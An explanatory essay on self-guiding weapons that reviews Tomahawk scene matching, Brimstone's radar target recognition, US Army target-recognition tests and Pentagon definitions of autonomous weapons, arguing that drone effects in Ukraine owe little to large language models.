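# Computer-vision targeting in drones and missiles before large language models, and what it shows about crediting battlefield effects to recent AI

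## Self-guiding weapons and the computer vision behind them

A self-guiding weapon is a missile, bomb or drone that steers itself for at least part of its flight. Many do so with computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images. Weapons have carried computer vision software since the 1980s, when the American Tomahawk cruise missile began to check its position by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The software later went into anti-tank missiles and into loitering munitions, which wait over an area and then dive on a target. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it has also gone into some FPV ("first-person-view") drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera, often straight into the target.

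Drones have become the standard example of what recent AI is doing to war. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, declared that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems" in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners for AI model training*. The head of the ministry's AI centre, Danylo Tsvok, told the Associated Press (2026) that AI was already helping Ukraine to hold territory, though full integration might be years away. In Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command through an effort called Project Agincourt. As Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports, Hegseth likened cheap drones to the longbow, the "new technology" with which the English beat French armour in 1415. (English archers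 had already used the longbow at Crécy, in 1346.)

Academics make this connection too. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) write that military AI stayed marginal for decades because it worked badly. They then point to the strong performance of large models and to AI's arrival on the battlefield, giving Ukraine's autonomous drones as their first example. Large models include large language models (LLMs), which are very large neural networks trained mainly on text, and similar models that handle images as well as text. The public came to know LLMs through ChatGPT in November 2022.

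But the software aboard the drones is mostly of an older kind. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that developers trained small models on small datasets, to fit cheap chips, and borrowed freely from open-source vision software. Few drones had even this software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, in a year when it built nearly two million drones. So although drones may be transforming the war while AI improves very fast, their effect may owe little to that improvement.

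### Who does what in an attack

Sorting this out takes a finer description than "AI drone". An attack breaks down into steps:

1. Search: look over an area where there may be targets.
2. Detect: notice that something is there.
3. Classify: work out what it is, say a tank, a truck or a farmer's tractor.
4. Choose: decide to attack this one.
5. Track: keep hold of it while it moves, or while the weapon does.
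6. Steer: fly the weapon into it.
7. Strike: set off the warhead.

Software can do any one of these while a human does the rest. Gregory Allen describes an example, the Israeli attack drone Orbiter 1K, in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a 2022 CSIS commentary. Operators at a ground station watch the drone's video and choose a target from it, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone to it. If the software also drew labelled boxes around vehicles in the video, it would be detecting and classifying as well, but a person would still choose the target.

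Militaries divided the work this way long before weapons used computer vision. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), SAGE, the American air-defence system of the late 1950s, combined radar reports into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed its operators which defences were in range. The operators then ordered the attack.

In Ukraine the software usually covers only part of the sequence. The CSIS interviews found target recognition (software that detects and classifies objects) and last-mile guidance, which steers a drone through its final approach after someone has chosen the target. They found no systems that routinely completed the whole sequence alone, and people still decided whether to attack. This was the situation in early 2025, and some Russian drones have since gone further.

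### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual dividing line is the fourth step, the choice. It comes from a US Department of Defense policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department adopted the definition in 2012 and has barely changed it since. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter little.

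A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It remains semi-autonomous even if software finds and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks them, times the shot and guides the weapon in, as long as a person decides what to hit.

The Pentagon's directive classifies fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous. A soldier launches a Javelin at a tank or a Stinger at an aircraft, and the missile homes in without further help. Allen uses both in his CSIS commentary to show that a weapon can guide itself without being autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. Missiles that lock on only after launch are harder to classify, because nobody has shown them their particular target beforehand. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely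 as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Drones that only finish an attack a pilot began belong with the fire-and-forget missiles. The pilot picks out a truck, jamming (radio interference) cuts the link, and the drone carries on to the same truck. An older version of the Department of Defense directive required that a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link not select a new target that no operator had chosen. That sentence is not in the 2023 text, but under the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, a drone that loses its pilot and then looks for a different truck still becomes an autonomous weapon, even if it has the same hardware and most of the same software as one that carries on to the original truck.

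In the definition, a "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. The Department of Defense says that a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, does not qualify. This matters a lot for computer vision because recognition software identifies classes. It can label an object as a tank, but the information that it is the tank a commander chose has to come from somewhere else. An operator who tells a drone to hit any tank it finds in a given valley has therefore launched an autonomous weapon, even if the operator defined the valley's borders carefully.

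The directive does not make clear whether drones may hunt down the members of a proper target group one by one after the group has scattered. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive.

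The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the terms used in public debate. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", who must choose the target. Supervised autonomous weapons have a human "on the loop", who can watch and stop an attack. Fully autonomous weapons have the human "out of the loop". The same weapon can be used in more than one of these ways. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, according to Just Security, that the operator still had to approve each attack, so the drones' ability to act alone was not being used.

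The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not forbid fully autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Most must pass a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before use in the field. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

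Whether a weapon counts as autonomous doesn't depend on how advanced its software is. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, can loiter for hours, detect enemy radars and attack them. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, though it needs neither a camera nor a neural network. A modern drone with a neural network may be only semi-autonomous, because a pilot picks every target. You can therefore infer very little about a weapon's software from who chooses its targets, or the reverse.

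The American definitions may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the stated aim as to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text seems to have appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

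Ukraine, where most of the evidence comes from, had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon in March 2025, according to CSIS, and does not appear to have one now. Rules that the government adopted in March 2026 list what counts as military AI goods, such as programs, databases and models, but a detailed summary by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), mentions no definition of an autonomous weapon. The government has planned a general AI bill for the last quarter of 2026 (CMS, *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*). That bill may not provide a definition either, because Ukraine deliberately leaves defence out of its AI regulation for fear of handing Russia an advantage (International Bar Association, *Regulation of artificial intelligence*).

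CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned system, or for one with some basic automatic function. Fedorov's line about the future of warfare may reflect this broad usage. He went on to speak of drones that spot targets faster and help to inform decisions, and neither of those capabilities would make a drone an autonomous weapon under the directive.

### The kinds of vision software

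The steps of an attack use several different techniques. Image matching compares a camera's view with a stored picture. Cruise missiles use a form called scene matching, which compares the view with a stored picture of the ground to find the missile's position, without having to recognize buildings or tanks. Engineers also wrote rules by hand, working out what a target should look like to a sensor, such as its size and shape, and writing tests for it. Javelin and Stinger also predate neural-network vision, and Allen describes their heat-image processing as once state of the art.

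A detector is a neural network that marks objects in an image and assigns each to a learned class such as "truck". It learns from large numbers of pictures labelled by people, not from hand-written rules, and those pictures have to resemble the images it will process in use. Allen pointed out in 2022 that labelled satellite photographs would not be suitable for training a drone's targeting software, and that armies rarely get many good pictures of enemy equipment before a war. A tracker is simpler. It follows one chosen patch of the picture from frame to frame without identifying what the patch shows, so it suits a drone whose pilot has already recognised the target.

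Large models came last and can answer ordinary-language questions about a picture, including ones they were not specifically trained on. They need far more computing power than the small, cheap chips on most attack drones can supply.

Everything before large models in that sequence is pre-LLM vision, a label that refers to the technique rather than the year of manufacture. A drone built in Ukraine in 2026 with a compact detector and tracker on board uses pre-LLM vision, even if its detector is new and much better than anything available in 2021. Ukraine's current training effort looks largely like this sort of work. Asters reports that the defence ministry's AI platform lets companies train neural networks on large stocks of labelled photographs and video. However, a large model on the ground could label the pictures used to train a small detector. The detector in the air would still be pre-LLM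 vision, but recent AI would deserve some credit for how well it works.

Researchers have given this middle ground relatively little attention. Garcia and Katirai observe that recent scholarship on military AI centres on either autonomous weapons in general or language models in military planning and decisions. They give three citations but no count of the literature, so this is an informed impression. To address the gap, they studied who funds computer vision. They examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44% of them. About 30% of those with ties did not disclose them publicly.

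That finding is about companies and does not separate surveillance from weapons, so it cannot show which software runs in which drone. The two researchers looked at sponsors partly because it is often impossible to trace a technique to a finished weapon from public data without a whistleblower. They also write that AI's harms were largely theoretical until the technology became good enough to use. But by then, dozens of armies had spent decades firing missiles that processed images to find their way to a target.

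## Tomahawk and the matching of camera images to stored pictures

People wanted software that could pick targets out of a photograph before any of those missiles existed. In October 1960 Arthur Lundahl, who ran the photo-reading centre of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), asked for machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and, eventually, find particular shapes "as a means of target recognition". *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) reconstructs the episode from declassified files. Lundahl had too much film to examine. Seven weeks before his request, the first successful American photo satellite had sent back pictures covering more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 spy-plane flights combined. His staff were already keeping up only by working overtime, which he estimated at some 200,000 hours in one building.

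John Cain, the centre's research chief, described the need more exactly in 1963. Most pictures showed either nothing of interest or a known site where nothing had changed, and trained people spent much of their time establishing that. Cain wanted a machine to do this initial check. His main candidate was the perceptron, an early neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, which learned from examples to sort simple images. The Navy had funded the work but was about to stop. Cain's staff attended two days of briefings and reported on them in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized)and Conflex(Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), whose title is partly redacted. They judged the research sound but slow, and recommended supporting it.

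*Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) reports modest results from a machine that took in images through a square of 400 light sensors and had no shades of grey. Real aerial photographs came out as a jumble of black spots, so the experimenters traced objects from photographs, filled in the outlines and projected the silhouettes instead, always the right way up. After training on a ship, the machine detected it in 20 of 24 trials against a cluttered background that stood in for glare on the sea, but also reported a ship in 3 of 24 trials that contained only clutter. It did better with an aircraft parked inside a protective embankment, with 11 detections in 12 trials and 2 false alarms in 36.

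These samples are tiny, but they show why the job was hard. Cain wanted to search film that was mostly empty. A machine that mistakenly detects a ship in one of every eight empty pictures would flag 1,250 out of every 10,000, and someone would have to check them all.

Real photographs raised two more problems. Before a machine can identify an object, it has to find where the object begins and ends. This was one of the hardest parts, according to a design paper attached to the CIA memo, because objects touch, overlap and run together in shadow. The machine also needed every object at a standard size and orientation. In January 1966 the centre signed a new contract for automatic target recognition that left out the perceptron. According to the contract's justification, all the systems built so far had "serious deficiencies" for practical use. O'Connor blames slow computers and a shortage of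 training pictures, neither of which anyone could fix for decades. The centre continued to fund other approaches.

Irwin (2024, *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*) places these tests near the start of automatic target recognition and argues that institutions had decided what counted as a "target" before any person or machine looked for one. With the Tomahawk, they also chose the specific building in advance.

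### How the Tomahawk checks its position

The Tomahawk is a jet-powered cruise missile that American ships and submarines fire at land targets more than 500 miles away. It follows a planned route by inertial guidance, keeping a running total of its movements since launch. Small errors in that total grow during flight, so the missile needs outside checks. On the early models, a radar altimeter measured the height of the ground below, and the computer compared the result with a stored profile of the terrain. Closer to the target, a more precise camera-based system took over, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC).

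Navy engineers in Indianapolis invented DSMAC in the 1970s, and Carr and Sobek described it in *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)* (1980). The fullest public account is *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994) by Irani and Christ, two engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory who worked on the system.

Before launch, an analyst searches reconnaissance photographs for a stretch of ground with a distinctive pattern. Software converts the chosen photograph to a view from straight above and reduces it to a coarse grid of cells, each white if it is brighter than its surroundings and black if it is darker. The missile carries this small map. When it reaches the place, its camera photographs the ground and its computer reduces each frame in the same way. Comparing each cell with its surroundings removes most differences in lighting, because a pale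 roof is brighter than the car park beside it even on a dull day.

The computer then lays the frame over the map in every possible position and counts the cells that agree. As a formula, the score at one position is

$$S(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big[\,F(i,j)=M(i+u,\;j+v)\,\big]$$

where F is the frame, M is the map, N is the number of cells in the frame, and u and v say how many rows down and columns across the frame has moved. The square bracket counts 1 when the two cells have the same colour and 0 when they differ. A perfect match scores 1, and two unrelated patterns score about one half, because black and white cells agree by luck half the time.

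Here is a toy version, with 1 for white and 0 for black. The map has three rows of five cells and the frame three rows of three:

```
Map            Frame
1 1 0 0 1      0 0 1
0 1 1 1 0      1 1 0
1 0 1 0 0      1 0 1
```

Put the frame at the left edge of the map, then move it two columns to the right:

| Row | Frame | Map at offset 0 | Cells that agree | Map at offset 2 | Cells that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
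| 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 1 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 3 | 1 0 0 | 2 |
| Score | | | 4/9 = 0.44 | | 8/9 = 0.89 |

The position in between scores 3/9, so offset 2 is the best match, even though one cell has changed since the map was made (because of a parked lorry, for example). If the missile's navigation system had put it at offset 0, the missile is two cells to the right of where it should be. Each cell covers a known distance on the ground, so the computer can correct the estimate and steer the missile back on course.

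With only nine cells, unrelated patterns will agree on eight or more about once in fifty tries, so 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks. Real frames have many more cells, which keeps chance scores closer to one half, but a real map also has many more wrong positions where a high score can occur. DSMAC therefore uses several frames. The computer tracks how far the missile moves between pictures and uses this to work out how far the best match should move. The version used in 1991 accepted a fix only if at least two frames out of three fitted the missile's motion. Its successor shifts the whole set of scores from each frame to allow for the motion and adds them up. The total at the true position grows with every frame while the accidental peaks average out, and Irani and Christ write that this can work even when no single frame contains a detectable match.

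DSMAC doesn't have to find edges, the problem that held up the CIA's contractors, and the missile's flight data give the picture's size and orientation to within small errors. The engineers had not solved the problem of finding edges. When Irani and Christ needed software to line up two images for their own analysis, they rejected methods that look for edges and objects as too complex and unreliable, and reused DSMAC's black-and-white comparison.

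### The Gulf War record

The United States first used the Tomahawk in combat in January 1991, against Iraq. The Navy launched 288, of which 282 went into cruise flight. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85% had hit their intended targets.

The estimate did not hold up when the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the Navy's research centre, and the Defense Intelligence Agency re-examined the damage photographs. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later published a censored account of their findings. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many postwar claims for the Tomahawk and other advanced weapons were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. It also reported that about as many Tomahawks had failed to reach their targets as had hit them. Censors deleted the percentages, but the Los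 Angeles Times' *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* had already put the hit rate at slightly more than half.

Even that was generous, because the analysts counted a hit if a missile landed some way off and a fragment damaged its target. The Joint Chiefs had been more generous still, crediting the Tomahawk with all the damage at its aimpoints, including those that other American weapons had also attacked.

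Guidance was probably to blame for the smaller part of the shortfall. CNA's *Desert Storm Firsts* gives hit rates of 80% and 90% for the first two sorties, and reports that by the third fewer than half the missiles reached their targets, apparently because the Iraqis had begun to shoot them down. Late in the morning of 1 February, six missiles flew toward an airfield near Baghdad and two arrived. GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995) calculates that more than 75% of the missiles that reached the target area and were programmed to finish in a dive struck the intended point. Guidance failures can't be fully separated from shootdowns, because the records count both missiles that got lost and missiles that were shot down as no-shows. But in two raids on Baghdad in 1993, the same model's success rates were roughly 20 to 35 percent above those of 1991.

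In one of those raids, on the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence, three of the 23 missiles missed the points the Navy wanted to hit because an error in the mission-planning software had given them the wrong points, which they struck. In 1991 American intelligence had been wrong about the function of five aimpoints, and the missiles could not detect that error either. DSMAC recognised a place by features such as roofs and roads, which would have matched just as well if the Iraqis had moved out of a building the week before and a school had moved in.

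People searched for, identified and chose the targets, often long before launch, and the software steered the missile. Irani and Christ call the Tomahawk "autonomously guided", which is fair, but it was not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. It could not attack a tank or anything else that might have moved, because planners had to enter the target's location before launch. The British Brimstone missile later used hand-written rules to recognise a class of vehicle, which is a separate ability.

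### When the ground stops matching the picture

The reference photographs were usually weeks or months old by the time a missile flew over the scene, and much could have changed since. Shadows were a particular problem because they move from one side of a building to the other between morning and afternoon. The best match tends to move with them, so the computer could settle on a slightly wrong position instead of finding none. Shadows disappeared under high cloud and at night, when a strobe light on the missile lit the ground. Planners would have liked a second photograph of each scene without shadows, but they could rarely get one because a cloud had to block the sun without blocking the camera. Instead, analysts blended the shadows into their surroundings by hand on a screen and measured how much of the black-and-white picture changed.

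Seasonal changes also affected matching. Irani and Christ compared two reconnaissance images of a city with many trees, one in leaf and one bare, and concluded that a map made in summer would be unlikely to match reliably in winter. Maps therefore had a limited life, and analysts checked them against new photographs at planned intervals. Forecasts of how well a scene would match were also imperfect. For one scene, the planning model predicted that small errors in scale and rotation would lower the score by 2%, but in test flights they lowered it by 8%.

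Desert terrain offered little pattern to match. Navy officials told GAO that Iraq's flat, featureless terrain was perhaps the hardest possible for preparing reference scenes, both for the camera and for the radar altimeter. Planners found few usable routes and repeatedly sent missiles along the same ones, which may have shown Iraqi gunners where to aim. If so, the navigation method contributed to some of the losses to gunfire.

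The Navy's remedy was to add Global Positioning System (GPS) navigation to Tomahawks delivered from 1993. Planners no longer had to find distinctive ground along the whole route, though the missile still needed scene matching for its full accuracy. GAO noted in 1997 that GPS might create a new vulnerability to jamming.

Scene matching is in demand again largely because of jamming. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian study of November 2026, explains that a drone or missile that navigates with an ordinary camera depends less on satellite signals, so blocking or faking them is less likely to throw it off course. The study says the approach is not new and traces it to DSMAC on the Tomahawk in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses a version of the technique, with an onboard control system built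 around a processor design from the mid-1980s. Some of Russia's long-range Geran drones now also navigate by camera, using a computer the size of a credit card.

The main change is the price. A method that once needed specialised electronics in a missile costing more than a million dollars can now run on a cheap civilian computer in a mass-produced drone. Molfar and AIN describe the current versions as using AI algorithms, and newer software may well cope better with snow or moving shadows than a count of matching cells does. But the current versions do the same job as DSMAC, and that job doesn't require a large model.

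It has the same limit. Molfar and AIN point out that a long-range drone without a good communications link can attack only sites whose coordinates someone already knows. To hit a moving target, it needs either a link to an operator or software that can detect and classify targets by itself.

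## Brimstone and target recognition by hand-written rules

British engineers designed the Brimstone missile to hit vehicles that might have moved by the time it arrived. A pilot could fire it toward an area that probably contained enemy tanks and then turn back. The missile would search the area with radar, identify the tanks and attack one. Radar sensing isn't strictly computer vision, but Brimstone detects, classifies and selects targets, the same steps that people now associate with AI drones. It entered service in 2005 and, as far as public descriptions show, used no neural network trained on examples.

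The Royal Air Force (RAF) began looking for such a weapon in the early 1980s, when it expected to face far more Soviet tanks than it could stop. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, gives the fullest history. RAF analysts concluded that a war in Europe would be over before Britain could train new crews or take delivery of new aircraft, so existing crews would need to survive several missions each. The RAF wanted a missile that found its own targets largely so that pilots could leave after firing. The government stopped funding the project in 1990, but the Gulf War revived it. Brimstone won the contract in 1996 mainly because aircraft could fire it from a safer distance than competing weapons.

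### How the missile finds a tank

*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, by RAF squadron leader Mulholland (2006), lists what the crew enters before launch: the target's expected position, where the missile should start and stop searching, and where it should destroy itself if it has found nothing. Setting the starting point beyond friendly troops lets the missile fly over them without considering them as targets.

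The radar transmits at 94 gigahertz, and its wavelength of about three millimetres lets a small antenna in the missile's nose form a narrow beam and pick up fine detail. The beam is one degree wide, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* (2012), and rain, smoke and dust have little effect on it. As the missile flies forward, the radar builds a picture of the ground, and software compares each object with a stored library of targets. Think Defence reports that the missile can distinguish a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, and that it chooses the point of impact to suit the type of target.

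The exact tests are secret, but in principle a radar picture shows an object's size, its rough shape and how strongly its parts reflect. A tree may be as big as a tank but reflects differently from metal plate, and a warehouse may reflect strongly but is much too long. The missile rejects objects that fail such tests. It also rejects any object outside the search area, even one that matches a tank perfectly.

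Crews can fire up to twelve missiles at once. The software keeps them from all hitting the same tank by assigning each one a different position in the enemy column, such as the first vehicle or the third. When the enemy has spread out, each missile gets a different patch of ground to search. The missiles don't have to communicate with each other for this. A crew that fired Brimstones at whatever armour was in an area would arguably be using an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, though firing them at a particular formation that had already been found might not count.

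In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit, according to Mulholland. Think Defence quotes another account of that year's tests in which 30 of 31 hit, including shots at real tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. The two may count different sets of firings, but both hit rates are about 96%. Mulholland also quotes Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup, who estimated that it would once have taken 21 Jaguar bombers to destroy one Soviet tank, while a single aircraft with Brimstones could destroy a dozen. Stirrup was to some extent making a sales pitch, but he was claiming an enormous battlefield effect for a weapon whose software predates modern neural networks.

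The trials showed that the missile could find armoured vehicles on a test range. The published figures do not include false alarms, so they don't show how often it would have attacked the wrong target, such as a bus.

### Why the RAF added a laser

This mattered as soon as the missile was ready, because the RAF was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had few tanks and lived among civilians. Crews had to identify a target positively before attacking it. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on the radar. Even perfect recognition of vehicle types would have been of limited use, since a vehicle's type did not settle whether attacking it was lawful.

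The Ministry of Defence signed a contract for a second seeker in August 2007. FlightGlobal reported the following June that the head of the RAF had confirmed the work, and described its purpose as putting a "man in the loop" to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong thing. The new seeker homes in on laser light reflected from the target. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground keeps the laser on a vehicle, and can watch it until the missile hits. In a combined mode, that person chooses the vehicle with the laser, and the radar and its older software help the missile track it if it is moving fast.

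The laser version cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile, according to a 2010 parliamentary answer that Think Defence reproduces. The laser version kept the radar-only mode, and the manufacturer still advertises the choice. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017) lists "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement" among the missile's selling points.

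Sources disagree on when the RAF first fired the new version. Tornado aircraft carried it over Iraq on 18 December 2008 but did not fire it. CSIS places the first combat shot in Afghanistan in June 2009, and the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* also gives 2009. A 2011 FlightGlobal report gives 2008, probably confusing the first flight carrying the missile with the first shot.

Brimstone's reputation comes mostly from its use in Libya in 2011. The British government's *Brimstone missiles destroy armoured vehicles in Libya* (2011) reports that an early strike destroyed three armoured vehicles in Misrata and three in Ajdabiya. Defense Media Network reports that the campaign used more than 120 of the missiles, with a 98% success rate. CSIS repeats that rate and reports that the head of the RAF told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the missile had performed exactly as expected.

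The 98% comes from MBDA, though, and appears in FlightGlobal's report of an order the company announced on 14 September 2011. Until then, according to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), crews in both Libya and Afghanistan had fired Brimstones singly, with laser guidance. The rate therefore measures how well the missile hit what a person had pointed at, and is almost no evidence of how well it recognised targets.

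The next day the RAF used the radar mode in combat for the first time. NATO had found a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, in the Libyan desert, and Tornados fired some two dozen missiles at them (22, according to Think Defence). Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, about one for every three missiles. That ratio is a lower bound on the missiles' success, because the ministry thought others were probably destroyed or badly damaged without burning, and it was still assessing the results when it published the figure. The conditions also suited the software unusually well, because people had already found the vehicles, recognised them as military and chosen the area.

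Britain fired 230 Brimstones in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and mid-September 2016, according to a parliamentary answer quoted by Think Defence, but the answer does not give a figure for each mode. Britain began sending Brimstones to Ukraine in 2022. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power analyst Justin Bronk called the first version of the missile the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon yet used in the war, because it could find and destroy vehicles in an area assigned to it. That version had entered RAF service in 2005.

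### What American testers measured

Brimstone's designers published little about how their software performed, but the US Army tested similar software. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviews a decade of this work at Army laboratories, which had evaluated more than 75 systems since the early 1980s. Most of its results are for heat images of military vehicles.

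They mainly measured detection probability, the share of real targets that the software reports, and the false alarm rate, the number of harmless things it reports per square degree of the view. Each side of a square degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Neither number means much without the other, since software that reports everything it sees will detect every target.

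Designers can trade missed targets for false alarms. The software scores each object by how closely it resembles a target and reports those above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also more harmless objects. Testers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, with detection probability on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal. A better system has a curve that is higher and further to the left.

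The target-recognition systems of the early 1980s worked in stages. The software first picked out anything that contrasted strongly with its surroundings, then found the object's edges, joined them into an outline and filled that in to make a silhouette. It then measured features such as the length of the outline or the ratio of height to length, and compared them with the usual values for each type of vehicle. Sample images helped to set the boundaries between types, but engineers chose the measurements largely by intuition, whereas a neural network would have learned them.

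Even against plain backgrounds, these systems detected no more than 70% of targets, and they were hardly better than random guessing at telling one type from another. By the early 1990s, newer systems were comparing each object with stored pictures of vehicles, adjusted for size and angle. This method, which is closer to Brimstone's library, raised detection to around 80% when there was little or moderate clutter (objects that could be mistaken for a target).

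In one set of tests, people and software examined the same images, with little clutter. These are the averages:

| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 69% | 68% |
| False alarms per square degree | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Type correct, three choices | 71% | 66% |
| Type correct, eight choices | 29% | 59% |

The software found vehicles as well as people did, but it raised 35 times as many false alarms. Even the best system raised about four times as many false alarms as the worst human. When choosing among three vehicle types, the software identified them as well as people did, but it labelled 39% of army trucks as tanks or armoured personnel carriers. With eight types, it labelled the M60 tank as an anti-aircraft vehicle slightly more often than as an M60.

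Most of this testing used a model landscape at 1:400 scale, with vehicles, rocks and trees painted by hand to resemble a heat image. That let the Army show the same scenes to every system and measure progress over the years. The tests were a poor guide to battlefield performance, and Ratches and colleagues say they did not intend them as one. They also found that performance fell significantly when targets or conditions were not in a system's sample images.

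### From the test range to new terrain

Fourteen years later this was still the main problem. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, wrote that a measured curve applies only to the processor, scene, training images and test images that produced it. The same vehicle gives a different heat image at night, in winter, after rain or after firing its gun. Engineers could not photograph every combination, and government testers and manufacturers regularly argued over whether the sample of images was good enough.

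Images of military vehicles from military sensors were usually classified, so university researchers often developed their software on civilian cars on American highways. Artificial images were not much help either. Ratches reports that they gave about the same detection probability as real images but very different false alarm rates, probably because their backgrounds contained different things that could confuse the software.

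Nobody had a good way to measure how confusing a real background was, so trained observers rated clutter as low, medium or high. The rating depended on the target. In heat images of the American desert, cacti look like people but little looks like a car, so the same desert is much more cluttered for someone looking for soldiers than for someone looking for vehicles.

Ratches had spent almost 40 years at the Army's night-vision laboratory and had no obvious reason to disparage the field. He judged the technology unreliable for all but a few military uses, but admitted that this was hard to prove without citing classified work. Outsiders therefore have to take his judgment partly on trust, although the 1997 figures are consistent with it.

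The 1997 review calls acceptable autonomous operation "still an unattainable goal", a year after Britain had ordered Brimstone, a missile meant to operate autonomously. But Brimstone had an easier job than most of the systems the Army was testing. Ratches explains that recognition works better from the air than from the ground, because fewer things resemble a vehicle from above and the aircraft's height makes it easier to work out an object's size. Radar also measures distance directly. And the RAF had planned to use the missile against columns of Soviet armour, in areas that its crews marked out.

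### Why false alarms kept a person in the loop

Suppose an area contains 10 targets and 10,000 harmless objects, such as cars, sheds and boulders. A recogniser that finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects would report 9 real targets and 100 false ones. A weapon that picked at random from those reports would choose a harmless object about 92% of the time.

In general, if there are T targets and H harmless objects, and the software flags a share d of the targets and a share f of the harmless objects, the share of its reports that are real is

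$$\frac{dT}{dT+fH}$$

When H is a thousand times T, even a tiny f swamps the result. To make half the reports real in this example, the software would have to flag fewer than one harmless object in every 1,100. Designers could raise the threshold, or the crew could search a smaller area:

| | Harmless objects | Targets found | Harmless objects flagged | Real reports | False reports | Share real |
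|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Higher threshold | 10,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Small area around the targets | 100 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a search box helps a missile like Brimstone so much. With the same software, reports go from mostly wrong to mostly right because the person who drew the box has already ruled out 9,900 harmless objects. That person therefore deserves some of the credit for a good result.

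This also makes it harder to agree with the American Air Force colonel George Dougherty. In *Beast in the Machine* (2026), he observes that homing missiles already tell real targets from flares and decoys, and calls it "only a short step" from there to picking a target from among other objects. But a missile that searches a valley has thousands of candidates to choose from, while one that someone has aimed at an aircraft has only a handful, so the same error rate leads to far more mistakes.

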